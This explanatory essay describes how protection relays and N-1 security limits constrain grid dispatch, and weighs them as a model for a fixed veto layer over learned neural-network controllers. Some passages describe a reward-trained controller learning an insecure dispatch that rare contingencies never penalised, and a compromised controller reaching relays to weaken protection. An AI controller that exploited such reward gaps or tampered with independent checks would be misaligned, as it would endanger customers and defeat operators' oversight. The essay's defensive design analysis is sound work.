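# Protection relays and N-1 dispatch limits as a model for fixed safety checks on learned grid controllers

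## How a power grid is dispatched and protected

An electric power grid carries electricity from generators to customers over a network of high-voltage lines, transformers and substations. Every few minutes, an optimisation program chooses how much each generator should produce, a process called dispatch, and human operators monitor and correct the result. Fixed rules limit both the program and the operators. Operating standards require the grid to keep working after the sudden loss of any one important line, transformer or generator. Engineers call such a loss a contingency and the requirement N-1 security, because a grid of N components must still work with one missing. Separately, protection relays measure current, voltage or frequency at particular points and signal circuit breakers to open when the readings meet a fixed condition.

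Researchers now propose letting neural networks make some dispatch decisions. The power industry has long used simple rules to constrain complicated decisions, and this practice looks like a precedent for using neural networks safely. How well the precedent applies depends on what the rules do and when they act, both of which follow from the physics of the grid.

### Balance, flow and limits

Electricity travels at close to the speed of light. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, which investigated the August 2003 blackout, wrote that storing electricity in large quantities was not economical. Batteries have since eased that constraint somewhat, but supply from all sources must still match demand at every moment.

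A grid's frequency shows how closely supply matches demand. In North America, alternating current completes 60 cycles a second (60 hertz), and every conventional generator in a connected region turns in step with it. NERC, which sets North American reliability standards, compares such a region to a single large machine in its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021). When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency drops; the reverse happens when there is a surplus. Small deviations are constant and harmless, but large ones make turbines vibrate and can damage their blades.

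Power divides among all available paths in inverse proportion to their impedance, the opposition each path offers to alternating current. Suppose 300 megawatts must pass from one region to another over two parallel lines, and the second has twice the impedance of the first. The first line will carry 200 megawatts and the second 100. If the first can safely carry only 180, the operator cannot simply direct the extra 20 onto the second. Some equipment can alter impedance, but *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) notes that only a small subset of lines and transformers has it. Operators usually change which generators produce instead. In this example, the whole transfer has to fall to 270 megawatts, so relieving the first line of 20 megawatts means moving 30 megawatts of generation from one region to the other, probably at a higher price.

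A grid has to stay within several limits at once. Current heats a line, which makes the metal expand and the line sag. If the line sags too close to a tree, current can jump the gap. Because metal takes time to heat, operators use a normal rating and a higher one for emergencies. Voltage also has to stay within a band. Motors and transformers need reactive power to sustain their electric and magnetic fields, and on a heavily loaded grid it travels only short distances. A local shortage lowers the voltage and in extreme cases makes it collapse, while too high a voltage can break through insulation. Finally, the generators have to stay in step with one another. A short circuit can throw them out of step within a few cycles, long before a person could react.

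N-1 security applies these limits to events that have not happened yet. If the first line in the example trips, meaning it disconnects automatically, the whole transfer shifts to the second. Suppose the second line has an emergency rating of 250 megawatts. A transfer of 270 megawatts breaks no limit while both lines are working, but it would exceed that rating if the first line tripped. The operator must therefore hold the transfer to 250 megawatts from the start and pay for the unused capacity even when nothing goes wrong.

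### Who acts, and how quickly

Grid control operates on time scales that differ by a factor of more than ten thousand, and people make decisions only on the slower ones.

| Time scale | What acts | What it responds to | Who or what chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to seconds | Protection relays and circuit breakers | Current, voltage or frequency at one location | A fixed rule that engineers set in advance |
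| Seconds | Spinning mass and generator governors | Frequency at the generator | Physics, then a simple control law in each plant |
| Seconds to minutes | Automatic generation control | Frequency and exchanges with neighbouring areas | A central program |
| About five minutes | Dispatch | Measurements, demand, generators' offers and N-1 limits | An optimisation program under operators' supervision |
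| Minutes to hours | Switching of lines and substations | Congestion, maintenance and expected failures | Mostly human operators, with the help of studies |

Relays act fastest. A primary relay scheme typically operates in one cycle, about 17 milliseconds, according to PJM's *Relays* (2025), training material from the operator of a large grid in the eastern United States. Backup schemes may wait longer so that the relay nearest the fault can act first.

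The loss of a large generator, which NERC treats as a daily event, triggers most of the responses in the other rows. Frequency begins to fall at once. Energy stored in the spinning mass of the remaining generators slows the fall, and within seconds their governors, which work much like a car's cruise control, raise output. ERCOT's *Real-Time Market Operations* (2025), a course from the Texas grid operator, lists the thresholds for that grid. Generators holding reserve respond automatically from 59.983 hertz. At 59.85 hertz, a faster reserve joins them within 15 cycles, or a quarter of a second. At 59.70 hertz, relays take up to half a second to disconnect customers who have agreed to be cut off in return for payment. If the decline continues, other relays black out ordinary customers in blocks to save the rest of the system. PJM requires its member companies to have 25 to 30 percent of their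 peak load available for these blackouts, in steps of 5 or 10 percent.

These measures stop the frequency from falling further but do not return it to 60 hertz. Automatic generation control does that by sending generators new set points, and in Texas it runs every four seconds. The next dispatch run then divides production among the available plants at the lowest cost. Texas runs its dispatch every five minutes. PJM (2016) described the same interval for its own dispatch and said that an operator could start an extra run.

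Operators meanwhile have to prepare for the next failure, because losing a generator changes which contingencies are dangerous and may leave the grid no longer N-1 secure. Under the rule the Task Force recorded, they had at most 30 minutes to return the system to a state that could withstand the next-worst single loss.

Switching is unusual because a breaker moves in a fraction of a second, while the decision to move it usually takes far longer. In the ordinary form that Han and colleagues describe, the network's layout changes only between dispatch cycles. Exceptions include emergency actions such as deliberately splitting a grid into islands during a disturbance to keep the parts stable.

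### A check before the action and a disconnection after it

A protection relay monitors the current and voltage on equipment and does not receive dispatch orders. Instrument transformers scale the current and voltage down to levels that the relay can handle, and the relay compares the readings, or a quantity computed from them, with preset limits. It responds to the same readings in the same way whether the cause is a bad dispatch, a lightning strike or a stray balloon, which PJM lists among the causes of faults. The excessive current is already flowing by the time the relay operates, but the relay can limit the damage by disconnecting equipment.

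American regulation tries to keep relays from limiting dispatch. *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010), an order by the federal energy regulator FERC, approved a standard that requires relays to detect faults reliably without limiting how much power a line can carry or interfering with operators. But PJM warns its operators that on some lines the relay, rather than the conductor's heat limit, sets the maximum power the line may carry.

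N-1 limits, by contrast, apply before dispatch orders are sent. In Texas, a network security analysis runs before each dispatch cycle. It combines live measurements with a model of the network and a list of contingencies, and produces a set of transmission constraints and "shift factors", which measure how much each generator's output adds to or relieves the flow on a constrained line. The dispatch program then looks for the cheapest combination of outputs that satisfies these constraints and each generator's own limits. This procedure, called security-constrained dispatch, should prevent an insecure combination from ever becoming an order.

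A separate program, contingency analysis, simulates the listed failures from the present state of the grid and reports any violations. According to *Enhanced Energy Management System with Corrective Transmission Switching Strategy* (Li and Hedman, 2019), California's version simulates about 2,200 contingencies every five minutes, and New England's runs every six minutes and ranks the violations by severity. Because the program runs repeatedly, it also checks the grid state that the last dispatch produced. It warns operators and supplies constraints for the next round of dispatch, but it cannot stop the optimiser's orders from reaching the generators.

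The grid precedent includes both a check before an action and a relay's disconnection after it. The industry treats these as separate duties. Cook's NERC presentation *Electric Transmission 101* lists operating the system to withstand the loss of any element separately from protecting equipment from physical damage once a disturbance occurs. The check can prevent harm, but its reliability depends on its measurements, its network model and its list of contingencies. The relay needs no forecast or model of the whole grid, but it acts only after a disturbance has begun, and disconnecting a line pushes its power onto other lines.

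If a neural network replaced the optimiser, the relays would keep working because they do not depend on the optimiser, but the N-1 limits would be lost because they are constraints inside it. Contingency analysis would still report violations, but someone would have to give it, or a similar program, the authority to block an order. Such a check on a learned controller would therefore be partly new, even if all its components are familiar.

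### What a learned controller is, and where it might go

A learned controller is a control policy produced by training rather than written by an engineer. It is typically a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The training software tries actions on a simulated grid, receives a numerical reward (for example, for keeping lines within their limits at low cost), and adjusts the network's parameters to make well-rewarded actions more likely. After training, the controller turns measurements into an action with one quick computation.

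Much of the appeal of learned controllers is their speed, but their decisions are hard to inspect. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications*, note that deep networks typically have dozens of layers and millions or even billions of free parameters. A conventional dispatch program can also contain bugs or bad data, but its limits are explicit inequalities, so an engineer can check an answer by substituting it into them. A controller that has learned from rewards alone need not contain any such inequality. It may respect a line limit in every simulated case and still break it in a case that the simulator never produced.

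Researchers have proposed learned controllers for redispatch and voltage control. Redispatch means changing generators' outputs after the main dispatch to relieve an overloaded line. In voltage control, the controller adjusts generator voltages, transformer settings and banks of capacitors. A trained neural network can also replace the optimiser and approximate its answer much faster. *Learning the Optimal Power Flow* by Wolgast and Nieße (2024) is an example of this approach.

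Switching has attracted particular interest because opening a line or rearranging a substation can relieve congestion without paying any generator to change its output. Han and colleagues point out that the breakers are already in place and can often withstand tens of thousands of operations. But twenty switchable lines allow about a million on-off combinations, and conventional optimisation works poorly on combinatorial problems like this. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) applies a method inspired by AlphaZero, the game-playing program, to switching. Han and colleagues also stress that switching affects flows and stability across the whole network, whereas changes in generation or load have more local effects. This makes a wrong switching action harder to contain, and a check that examined only the switched line would miss most of the possible problems.

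A controller can make fast decisions without machine learning. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) presents one that draws candidate actions from libraries of network layouts, sensitivity calculations and convex optimisation, then uses a short forward simulation to choose among them. Chen and colleagues also review the use of machine learning in fault detection, protection and contingency analysis, which would have to stay fixed to serve as an independent check on a learned controller. They want interfaces through which people can validate what the learned systems produce. People could do this for dispatch decisions made every five minutes, but a relay operates in one cycle, which is too fast for human review.

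The proposal here is narrower. It keeps the learned controller and adds a veto layer, a fixed, non-learned check that can block, replace or cut short the controller's action. The layer also needs a fallback action, and on a grid even doing nothing has consequences. If the layer rejects a new dispatch and holds the old one while demand rises, the frequency starts to fall. The fallback therefore needs as much scrutiny as the check. With both the check and the fallback in place, can a simple, verifiable veto layer make an unverified optimiser acceptable?

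## How protection relays decide to trip

A protection relay has to distinguish a fault, usually a short circuit, from a heavy but tolerable load. It also has to distinguish a fault on the equipment it protects from one elsewhere, because every unnecessary trip weakens the grid. Engineers mostly use three rules. An overcurrent relay responds to the size of the current. A differential relay responds to the difference between the currents entering and leaving a piece of equipment. A distance relay responds to the ratio of voltage to current.

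Older relays carry out these rules with coils, springs and rotating discs. Microprocessor relays run several of the rules in software and, according to the manufacturer GE Vernova (2025), dominate new installations on distribution networks. For both types, an engineer chooses the formula and its settings in advance. Anyone with the settings and a record of the measurements can check with a pocket calculator whether the relay should have tripped. They could not do this for the machine-learned relays that some researchers propose.

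### Overcurrent relays

The simplest rule is to trip when the current exceeds a set value. This setting must be above the largest load the circuit normally carries and below the smallest current a fault at the far end would produce. Schneider Electric's *Overcurrent Protection for Phase and Earthfaults*, a chapter of an engineering guide, suggests a setting of at least 1.05 times the circuit's short-time rating, because a typical modern relay resets only when the current falls to 95 percent of the setting.

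On a network with a single source, power passes through several relays in series on its way to customers. A fault near the customers draws the same current through all of them, so a set value alone does not determine which relay should trip. Only the relay nearest the fault should trip, since that leaves the most customers connected. Engineers can arrange this by staggering the relays' delays. In one of Schneider Electric's examples, four relays in series have delays of 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 seconds, with the longest delay nearest the source. The drawback is that the most severe faults last longest, because faults near the source draw the largest currents.

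An inverse-time relay reduces this problem by tripping sooner when the current is higher. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes several such curves. Its "standard inverse" curve is

t = TMS × 0.14 / ((I/Is)^0.02 − 1)

where t is the tripping time in seconds, I the measured current, Is the set current and TMS a time multiplier that the engineer chooses for each relay. At ten times the set current, 10^0.02 is 1.0471, and 0.14 divided by 0.0471 is about 2.97. A relay with a time multiplier of 0.1 therefore trips after 0.30 seconds, and one with a multiplier of 0.2 after 0.59 seconds. At only twice the set current, the same two relays take about 1.0 and 2.0 seconds.

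If the relay nearer the fault has the multiplier of 0.1, it trips first and the other relay resets. The gap between their trip times must cover the time the breaker needs to interrupt the current, timing errors in both relays and a safety margin. Schneider Electric gives 0.3 seconds as a typical gap for modern numerical relays and 0.4 seconds for electromechanical ones. The gap in the example just about meets the figure for numerical relays. If the nearer relay or its breaker fails, the upstream relay still clears the fault at 0.59 seconds, but it disconnects more customers.

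### Differential and distance relays

A differential relay adds up the currents flowing into a transformer, a line or a section of a substation. In healthy equipment, the current flowing in equals the current flowing out, apart from small losses. A fault inside the equipment gives current another path, so the two no longer match. A fault outside the relay's zone raises both currents equally, so the relay needs no staggered delay.

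The sensors are imperfect, especially during large faults. Suppose 10,000 amperes pass through a healthy transformer to a fault beyond it, and one sensor wrongly reads 9,000. A relay with a fixed threshold of 500 amperes would trip unnecessarily. Engineers prevent this by making the threshold rise with the current. If the threshold is 30 percent of the average of the two readings, it is 2,850 amperes in this case, and the relay does not trip on the difference of 1,000. If the fault were inside the transformer and no current came out, the difference would be 10,000 amperes and the threshold 1,500, so the relay would trip.

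Differential relays need measurements from both ends of a line, which requires a communication channel when the line is long. A distance relay can work from one end alone, and the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force called it the most common protective device for transmission lines. The relay divides the voltage by the current to get an apparent impedance. During a fault, this roughly equals the impedance of the wire between the relay and the fault, so it indicates how far away the fault is. On a 40-ohm line, a fault 60 percent of the way along gives an apparent impedance of about 24 ohms.

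The relay has three zones. Zone 1 covers about 80 percent of the line and trips without delay. It stops short of the far end because measurement errors make a fault just before that point hard to tell from one just past it. Zone 2 reaches about 120 percent of the line's impedance, according to the wiki page *Distance Protection*, so it covers the whole line and some of what lies beyond. It trips after a delay so that relays on the next line can clear faults there first. Zone 3 reaches well past the line and serves as backup for other relays and breakers. In worked examples from NERC's *Protection System Reliability* (2009), a technical paper on redundancy, zone 2 operates after about 20 cycles (a third of a second) and zone 3 after 60 cycles (one second).

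A longer reach makes a relay more likely to trip under heavy load, because a heavy load also lowers the ratio of voltage to current. On a 345-kilovolt line, each conductor is at about 200 kilovolts to ground, so a load of 1,000 amperes gives a ratio of 200 ohms. If the voltage sags to 170 kilovolts and the current doubles, the ratio falls to 85 ohms. A zone 3 relay that reaches 100 ohms could then trip a line with no fault on it, as happened in Ohio in 2003. This calculation leaves out the phase angle between voltage and current, which relays also use to tell loads from faults, but the angle helps less when reactive power flows are high.

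### When a relay or a breaker fails

Engineers prepare for failures in the protection itself with redundancy, backup or both. GE Vernova defines redundant elements as parallel parts of the primary protection. NERC uses "backup" for protection that operates when the primary systems are unavailable. Backup is usually slower and often less selective than primary protection.

A breaker can stick even when the relay works correctly. Breaker-failure protection starts a timer when the relay sends its trip signal. If current is still flowing when the timer runs out, the scheme opens the neighbouring breakers, which takes more equipment out of service than the fault required. In one NERC example, normal clearing takes four cycles, two for the relay and two for the breaker. With a stuck breaker it takes 14, because the timer adds ten. If the relay fails, nothing starts the timer. Relays at other substations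 then clear the fault through their third zones, which takes 62 cycles in total, slightly more than a second.

A second is soon enough only if it falls within the critical clearing time, the longest a fault can last before generators fall out of step. In NERC's example, that limit is 22 cycles after a protection failure, so the remote backup would be too late. The owner would have to install redundant local protection or find a faster backup. On another line, where the critical clearing time is 50 cycles and remote backup clears the fault within 40, NERC considers a single local protection system sufficient.

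Even backup relays that act in time may disconnect too much. NERC compares two substations that each use a single relay to protect their busbars, the conductors where lines meet. If that relay failed at a small substation with two lines, relays at the far ends of the lines could take over without breaking any limit. At a large substation, the same failure would lead remote relays to disconnect three generators and seven lines, leaving voltages too low and other equipment overloaded. Because the relay setup is the same in both cases, engineers have to study the surrounding grid to judge a local rule, even though the relay can operate without such a study.

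### Missed trips and false trips

Protection engineers divide reliability into dependability, which means tripping when a trip is needed, and security, which means not tripping otherwise. Adding a second relay usually improves one and worsens the other.

Suppose each relay misses a fault with probability 0.01 and trips falsely with probability 0.01, and that the relays fail independently.

| Arrangement | Probability of missing a fault | Probability of a false trip |
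|---|---|---|
| One relay | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Either of two relays can trip | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Both of two relays must agree | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| Any two of three relays must agree | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

If each relay independently has a 0.01 probability of missing a fault and a 0.01 probability of tripping falsely, the chance of each error in the whole system depends on how the relays are combined. When either of two relays can trip, a miss requires both to fail, which has probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. A false trip requires only one error, which has probability 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. When both relays must agree, the probability of a miss is 0.0199 and that of a false trip is 0.0001. With three relays and a majority vote, either error requires at least two relays to be wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. Voting makes both misses and false trips less likely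 than with a single relay, but it requires a third relay and voting logic.

These gains depend almost entirely on the relays failing independently. Suppose a tenth of each relay's misses come from a cause that affects all the relays at once, such as a wrong line impedance in the study used to set them. This shared cause has probability 0.001. The chance of a miss rises to about 0.0011 when either of two relays can trip, and to about 0.0012 under two-of-three voting. Adding relays cannot bring it below 0.001, and if every failure had a shared cause, three relays would perform the same as one.

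Schweitzer, Whitehead and colleagues (2010), in *Line Protection*, extended this arithmetic to whole protection schemes, including sensors, wiring, batteries, communication channels and breakers. They calculated that a single scheme would fail to clear 2,562 faults in a million within six cycles. Duplicating the scheme reduced the number to 168, and full two-of-three voting reduced it to 160. The remaining 160 come from breakers that receive the signal but fail to interrupt the current, 80 at each end of the line, so adding relays would not lower the number.

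Adding shared failures raised the totals to 1,178 for the duplicated scheme and 1,170 for voting, about seven times as many. Nearly all of the increase comes from assuming that shared errors in settings or design contribute 500 misses per million at each end. Schweitzer and colleagues set that figure at half the rate they had assumed for errors in a single relay's settings, so the factor of seven is only as reliable as this guess. Still, any shared error rate of similar size would outweigh the independent failures that redundancy removes.

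Voting brings a larger gain in security. By the same calculations, a single scheme would trip falsely about once in 43 years, a duplicated scheme once in 37 and a full voting scheme once in about 1,100. If two of the three voting schemes share a battery system, a communication channel and a set of instrument transformers, the interval falls to 98 years. Such sharing is tempting because relays are comparatively cheap. Schweitzer and colleagues put the extra cost of a voting scheme at $28,970 if the batteries, channels and instrument transformers already exist.

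They also examined a common recommendation to buy redundant relays from different manufacturers, so that one design flaw cannot disable both. They argue that most shared failures come from settings and scheme design, which changing brands does not correct, and that two product lines give engineers more chances to make mistakes. All of them worked for a relay manufacturer, which has an interest in the answer. Their calculation does not settle the question either, because they assumed higher rates of settings errors for mixed brands and did not model a mixed-brand scheme with shared failures, where diversity ought to help.

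How a relay responds to a lost signal also affects the balance between misses and false trips. Relays at the two ends of a line can exchange signals to clear faults faster than zone 2 allows. In a permissive scheme, a relay that detects a fault in its longer zone trips quickly only if the other end sends a permission signal. In a blocking scheme, it trips unless the other end sends a blocking signal. A broken channel therefore causes missed or delayed trips in a permissive scheme and trips for faults on other lines in a blocking scheme. Schweitzer and colleagues calculated fewer misses for the blocking scheme than for the permissive one (2,122 per million against 2,562), but about twice as many false trips. Designers of a veto layer would similarly have to decide whether the controller's action goes ahead when the check returns no result.

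Whether a false trip or a missed fault is worse depends on the state of the grid. On a grid that is N-1 secure, a false trip removes one line, which operators have already prepared for, while a missed fault can damage equipment or throw generators out of step. It is therefore better to let either of two redundant relays trip the line. After several lines have gone, however, the next false trip may start a cascade. Wang and Thorp, in *Enhancing Reliability of Power Protection Systems Economically in the Post-Restructuring Era*, argue that redundant protection prevents damage to individual equipment but helps disturbances spread. They describe an earlier proposal for relays that would adapt to the condition of the system. Such relays could reduce false trips when the grid is under stress, but they would need information about the wider grid, and an error in that information could change what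 they do.

### What relays share with the rest of the grid

A relay works independently of dispatch, and would still trip if the control centre lost every computer, because it has its own inputs, power supply and means of acting. Current and voltage transformers supply its measurements. A battery in the substation powers the relay and the trip circuit because a fault can lower the ordinary supply voltage just when the relay must operate. The relay decides on site whether to trip, and a direct-current circuit carries the trip signal to a coil that releases the breaker.

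Two relays in the same substation may not be fully independent. NERC lists eight components that engineers should check for single failures: the current source, voltage source, relay, communication channel, direct-current circuitry, auxiliary relay, breaker trip coil and battery supply. In one example, a line has two relays with separate fuses, but both are powered through the same 60-ampere breaker, so opening that breaker disables all the local protection. NERC also advises against counting two optical fibres in one cable as separate communication channels.

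Shared instrument transformers can cause relays to miss a fault or to trip when they shouldn't. In another of NERC's examples, both relays depend on an old breaker's only set of current transformers. If that set's circuit fails, neither relay can detect a fault. A distance relay that loses its voltage signal divides zero voltage by a normal current and calculates an impedance of zero, which resembles a fault right next to the relay. Many relays detect the missing signal and switch to a rule based on current alone, which may trip the breaker for faults on other lines.

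Dispatch and protection can also share sensors and network data. Digital relays can send measurements to the control centre as well as trip breakers, so one faulty sensor can cause errors in both the relay and the dispatch software. Relay settings come from a network model because, as Schneider Electric notes, large-scale fault tests are normally impracticable. Dispatch software also uses a network model, and if both models take a line's impedance from the same incorrect record, the relay settings and the dispatch can both be wrong for that line.

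Dispatch can affect a relay without sending it anything, because the current that a fault draws depends on which generators are running and which lines are in service. Schneider Electric gives the example of a short 11-kilovolt cable. With a strong source behind the cable, a fault at the far end draws 8,800 amperes, so a relay set at that value would in theory protect the whole cable. With a weaker source, no fault on the cable draws more than 6,800 amperes, and the same relay would protect none of it. This is why engineers check settings against the weakest source they expect. But a learned controller might shut down generators or open lines in combinations that the settings study did not cover. The relay would then work as designed and still miss the fault. Limits on such a controller would therefore have to include the conditions under which the relay settings are valid.

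Engineers can change some digital relays' settings over a network from hundreds of kilometres away, which saves travel and speeds up corrections. An intruder with the same access could weaken the protection or open breakers when there is no fault. So could a faulty or compromised controller if its software can reach the relays. Keeping the controller and the relays apart therefore requires access controls as well as separate hardware.

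### Fixed rules for the whole system

Most relays protect particular equipment, but under-frequency load shedding protects the balance between supply and demand across the grid. It can work without a central computer because frequency is nearly the same throughout a connected region. Relays at many substations measure the frequency locally, and each disconnects preselected customers when it stays below a threshold for a set time.

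Engineers set relays to disconnect different groups of customers at different frequencies, so that a larger shortage disconnects more customers. Suppose a region with 10,000 megawatts of demand suddenly loses generation and is still 1,200 megawatts short after using its reserves, and each step disconnects 5 percent of the original demand. The first two steps remove 1,000 megawatts, but the frequency keeps falling because the region is still 200 megawatts short. The third step removes another 500, leaving a surplus of 300 that generators can correct by reducing output. Smaller steps would overshoot less but might act too slowly when the shortage is large. The thresholds must also be above the frequencies at which generators disconnect to protect their turbines, since losing those generators would deepen the shortage.

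Load shedding depends on an estimate of how much power each feeder, the line supplying a group of customers, will carry. On a sunny day, a feeder with many rooftop solar panels may draw little power or even export it, so disconnecting it helps little or makes matters worse. Load shedding is also a severe fallback, because it cuts off customers whom engineers selected in advance and who have usually done nothing to cause the emergency.

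A remedial action scheme detects a condition that engineers have studied beforehand and carries out a prepared response, such as disconnecting a generator, shedding load or rearranging the network. In the earlier example of two parallel lines, the operator had to hold the transfer to 250 megawatts because the second line could carry no more if the first one tripped. A scheme that disconnects at least 20 megawatts of generation at the sending end when the first line trips could allow a transfer of 270 megawatts. Reserves at the receiving end would replace the lost power.

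The grid gains capacity without a new line, but its N-1 security now depends on the scheme working. A missed operation would leave the second line above its emergency rating, and a false one would disconnect a generator unnecessarily. These schemes also tend to depend more on dispatch than ordinary relays do. They may need signals from several substations, and operators or control software may arm them only when the transfer is high. If a learned controller chose the transfers, an error in its model of the grid could also leave the scheme unarmed. A fixed response would not prevent this unless the arming signal came from separate measurements.

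### How engineers set, test and change relays

A settings study starts with a diagram of the network, the impedances of its equipment, the largest and smallest fault currents, and the largest loads, including the surges when motors start. In Schneider Electric's procedure, an engineer first chooses settings that clear the largest faults quickly and then checks them against the smallest. The engineer plots the curves of all the relays on a path on one graph to check that the gaps between them are wide enough. In the United States, the loadability standard that FERC approved in 2010 also requires a check that the settings do not restrict the power a line may carry.

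Before the relay enters service, technicians feed it test currents and voltages and confirm that it sends a trip signal at the right values and times. They must also test the wiring and the breaker, since a correct formula doesn't help if a sensor is connected backwards. Schweitzer and colleagues recommend peer review of settings, laboratory tests of standard schemes, written commissioning checklists and a record of every revision. They also admit that many in the industry keep settings files with little or no documentation and do not use commissioning plans.

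Thorough commissioning would roughly halve the misses of a single scheme, from an estimated 2,562 per million to 1,339, and reduce false trips by a similar proportion. These estimates assume that thorough tests and later analysis of relay records would remove 80 percent of settings errors. Field data give some support to this focus on settings. In one utility's records, settings and other human errors caused 45 percent of incorrect operations, while relay failures caused only 4.5 percent.

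Settings that were right can become wrong as the grid changes. A new generator or line alters fault currents, so engineers have to repeat the study for the relays it affects. If a line connects two companies, their engineers also have to coordinate the settings at each end. In November 2015, NERC's board adopted a proposed standard on this subject, PRC-027-1, and a formal definition of a "Protection System Coordination Study", an analysis of whether relays operate in the intended order during faults. A relay's rule is therefore fixed only between revisions, and each revision can introduce errors as well as correct them.

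Maintenance can also cause relays to trip wrongly. Wang and Thorp describe a disturbance in New York on April 26, 1995, which began because someone had left shorting bars on a test block, a panel where technicians connect test equipment. A relay operated as if a breaker had failed, so the breaker-failure scheme opened several breakers at one station and sent a trip signal to another, disconnecting the line between them. A real fault followed. The relays nearest to it cleared it correctly, but a distance relay at a third station tripped another line by mistake. Such hidden failures can go unnoticed until a disturbance exposes them, when losing more equipment does the most harm.

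## How N-1 limits constrain the dispatch

A relay's settings can stay the same for years, but N-1 limits change with the state of the grid. A transfer that is secure in the morning may be insecure by the afternoon because a line has gone out for maintenance or demand has shifted. The limits come from a fixed rule that no listed contingency may cause an overload, and every few minutes software works out what that rule implies for each generator.

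### The optimisation

For line losses, the security-constrained dispatch problem is:

minimise Σ c_g × P_g

subject to:

- Σ P_g = Σ D_i
- −F_l ≤ f_l ≤ F_l, for every line l
- −E_l ≤ f_l + LODF_l,k × f_k ≤ E_l, for every listed loss of a line k and every remaining line l

P_g is the output of generator g, and c_g is its cost per megawatt-hour. D_i is the demand at bus i, where a bus is a point that connects lines, generators or customers. Line l carries flow f_l and has a normal limit F_l and an emergency limit E_l. Each generator has a minimum and maximum output.

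Two sets of factors relate the generators' outputs to the flows on the lines. A power transfer distribution factor, or shift factor, is the change in a line's flow for each megawatt injected at one bus and withdrawn at a reference bus. A line outage distribution factor (LODF) is the share of a lost line's flow that moves to another line. *Topology-based Approximations for N-1 Contingency Constraints in Power Transmission Networks* (2022) shows that combining the two gives the flow after an outage directly from the generators' outputs. Each N-1 limit then becomes a linear inequality, which an optimiser can handle easily.

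Outage factors can be calculated from shift factors. Suppose one megawatt is transferred between the two ends of line k, with fraction a flowing over line k and fraction b over line l. The fraction that takes other routes around line k is 1 − a. If line k trips, all its flow has to take those routes, so line l picks up b/(1 − a) of it. If line k is the only connection between its ends, losing it splits the network in two, so a equals 1 and the formula divides by zero.

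The number of inequalities grows roughly with the square of the number of lines. In *Understanding the Inefficiency of Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch*, Hajiesmaili, Cai and Mallada (2017) count 2m(m − 1) extra inequalities for a network of m lines, which is 12 for three lines and about two million for a thousand. Most have no effect on the solution, and methods such as the one in *Fast Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow through Low-Impact and Redundancy Screening* (2019) are meant to discard them before the optimiser runs.

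### A three-bus example

Suppose three lines of equal impedance join three buses in a triangle. Customers at bus 3 need 200 megawatts. A generator at bus 1 can supply them for $20 a megawatt-hour and one at bus 2 for $50. Lines 1-3 and 2-3 can each carry 200 megawatts, and line 1-2 can carry 120. For now, the normal and emergency limits are the same.

Power from bus 1 can reach bus 3 directly or through bus 2. The second path has twice the impedance, so it carries a third of the power and the direct line carries the rest. If bus 1 supplies all the load, line 1-3 carries 133 megawatts and the other two lines carry 67 each. Every flow is within its limit, and the cost is $4,000 an hour.

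If line 1-3 trips, the share of its flow that moves to line 1-2 is (1/3)/(1 − 2/3) = 1. All 133 megawatts join the 67 already on line 1-2, which then carries 200 megawatts against a limit of 120. Because everything bus 1 produces has to leave over line 1-2 once line 1-3 is out, N-1 security caps bus 1 at 120 megawatts, and bus 2 has to supply the other 80. The cost rises to 120 × $20 + 80 × $50 = $6,400 an hour.

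| Output of bus 1 / bus 2 (MW) | State of the grid | Line 1-2 (limit 120) | Line 1-3 (limit 200) | Line 2-3 (limit 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 / 0 | Intact | 67 | 133 | 67 |
| 200 / 0 | Line 1-2 lost | – | 200 | 0 |
| 200 / 0 | Line 1-3 lost | 200 (overload) | – | 200 |
| 200 / 0 | Line 2-3 lost | 0 | 200 | – |
| 120 / 80 | Intact | 13 | 107 | 93 |
| 120 / 80 | Line 1-2 lost | – | 120 | 80 |
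| 120 / 80 | Line 1-3 lost | 120 | – | 200 |
| 120 / 80 | Line 2-3 lost | 80 | 200 | – |

With the secure dispatch, line 1-2 is nearly empty in normal operation, and there is no reason in the present flows to run a $50 generator. If a line fails once in 100,000 hours, a simulated year of training will probably not include the loss of line 1-3. A controller that learns from rewards would then earn a better reward from the insecure dispatch in every hour of that year.

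### Checking a controller's proposal

Suppose a learned controller proposes 200 megawatts from bus 1. A fixed check needs only the factors, the limits and the contingency list. It would find no violation on the intact grid or after the loss of line 1-2 or 2-3. After the loss of line 1-3, it would find line 1-2 at 167 percent of its limit and block the proposal. An engineer could confirm the result by hand without knowing anything about the controller.

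The check can pass a dispatch that is secure but needlessly expensive. Losing line 2-3 would send all of bus 2's output over line 1-2, so bus 2 cannot exceed 120 megawatts either. Any output from 80 to 120 megawatts at bus 1 is therefore secure, and the check would pass a proposal of 80 megawatts even though it costs $7,600 an hour.

A yes-or-no check can also block improvements. Suppose bus 1 is supplying 200 megawatts when hot weather lowers line 1-2's limit to 120. Bus 2's generator can add only 40 megawatts in the next five minutes, so the controller proposes 160 from bus 1 and 40 from bus 2. The loss of line 1-3 would still overload line 1-2, so a check that required full N-1 security would reject the order and leave the grid in a worse state than the proposed one. Designers would need a separate rule for insecure starting points, such as accepting any action that reduces the worst overload.

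Sometimes no dispatch can satisfy every N-1 limit. Suppose customers at bus 3 need 250 megawatts and both lines to bus 3 can carry that much. The possible loss of line 1-3 still caps bus 1 at 120 megawatts, and the possible loss of line 2-3 caps bus 2 at 120, so together they can supply only 240. Engineers call these conflicting contingencies. According to *Scalable Corrective Security-constrained Economic Dispatch Considering Conflicting Contingencies*, earlier methods always removed such contingencies from the problem, which means accepting the risk they pose. A veto layer's designers would have to decide beforehand which contingency to drop, or whether to cut 10 megawatts of demand instead.

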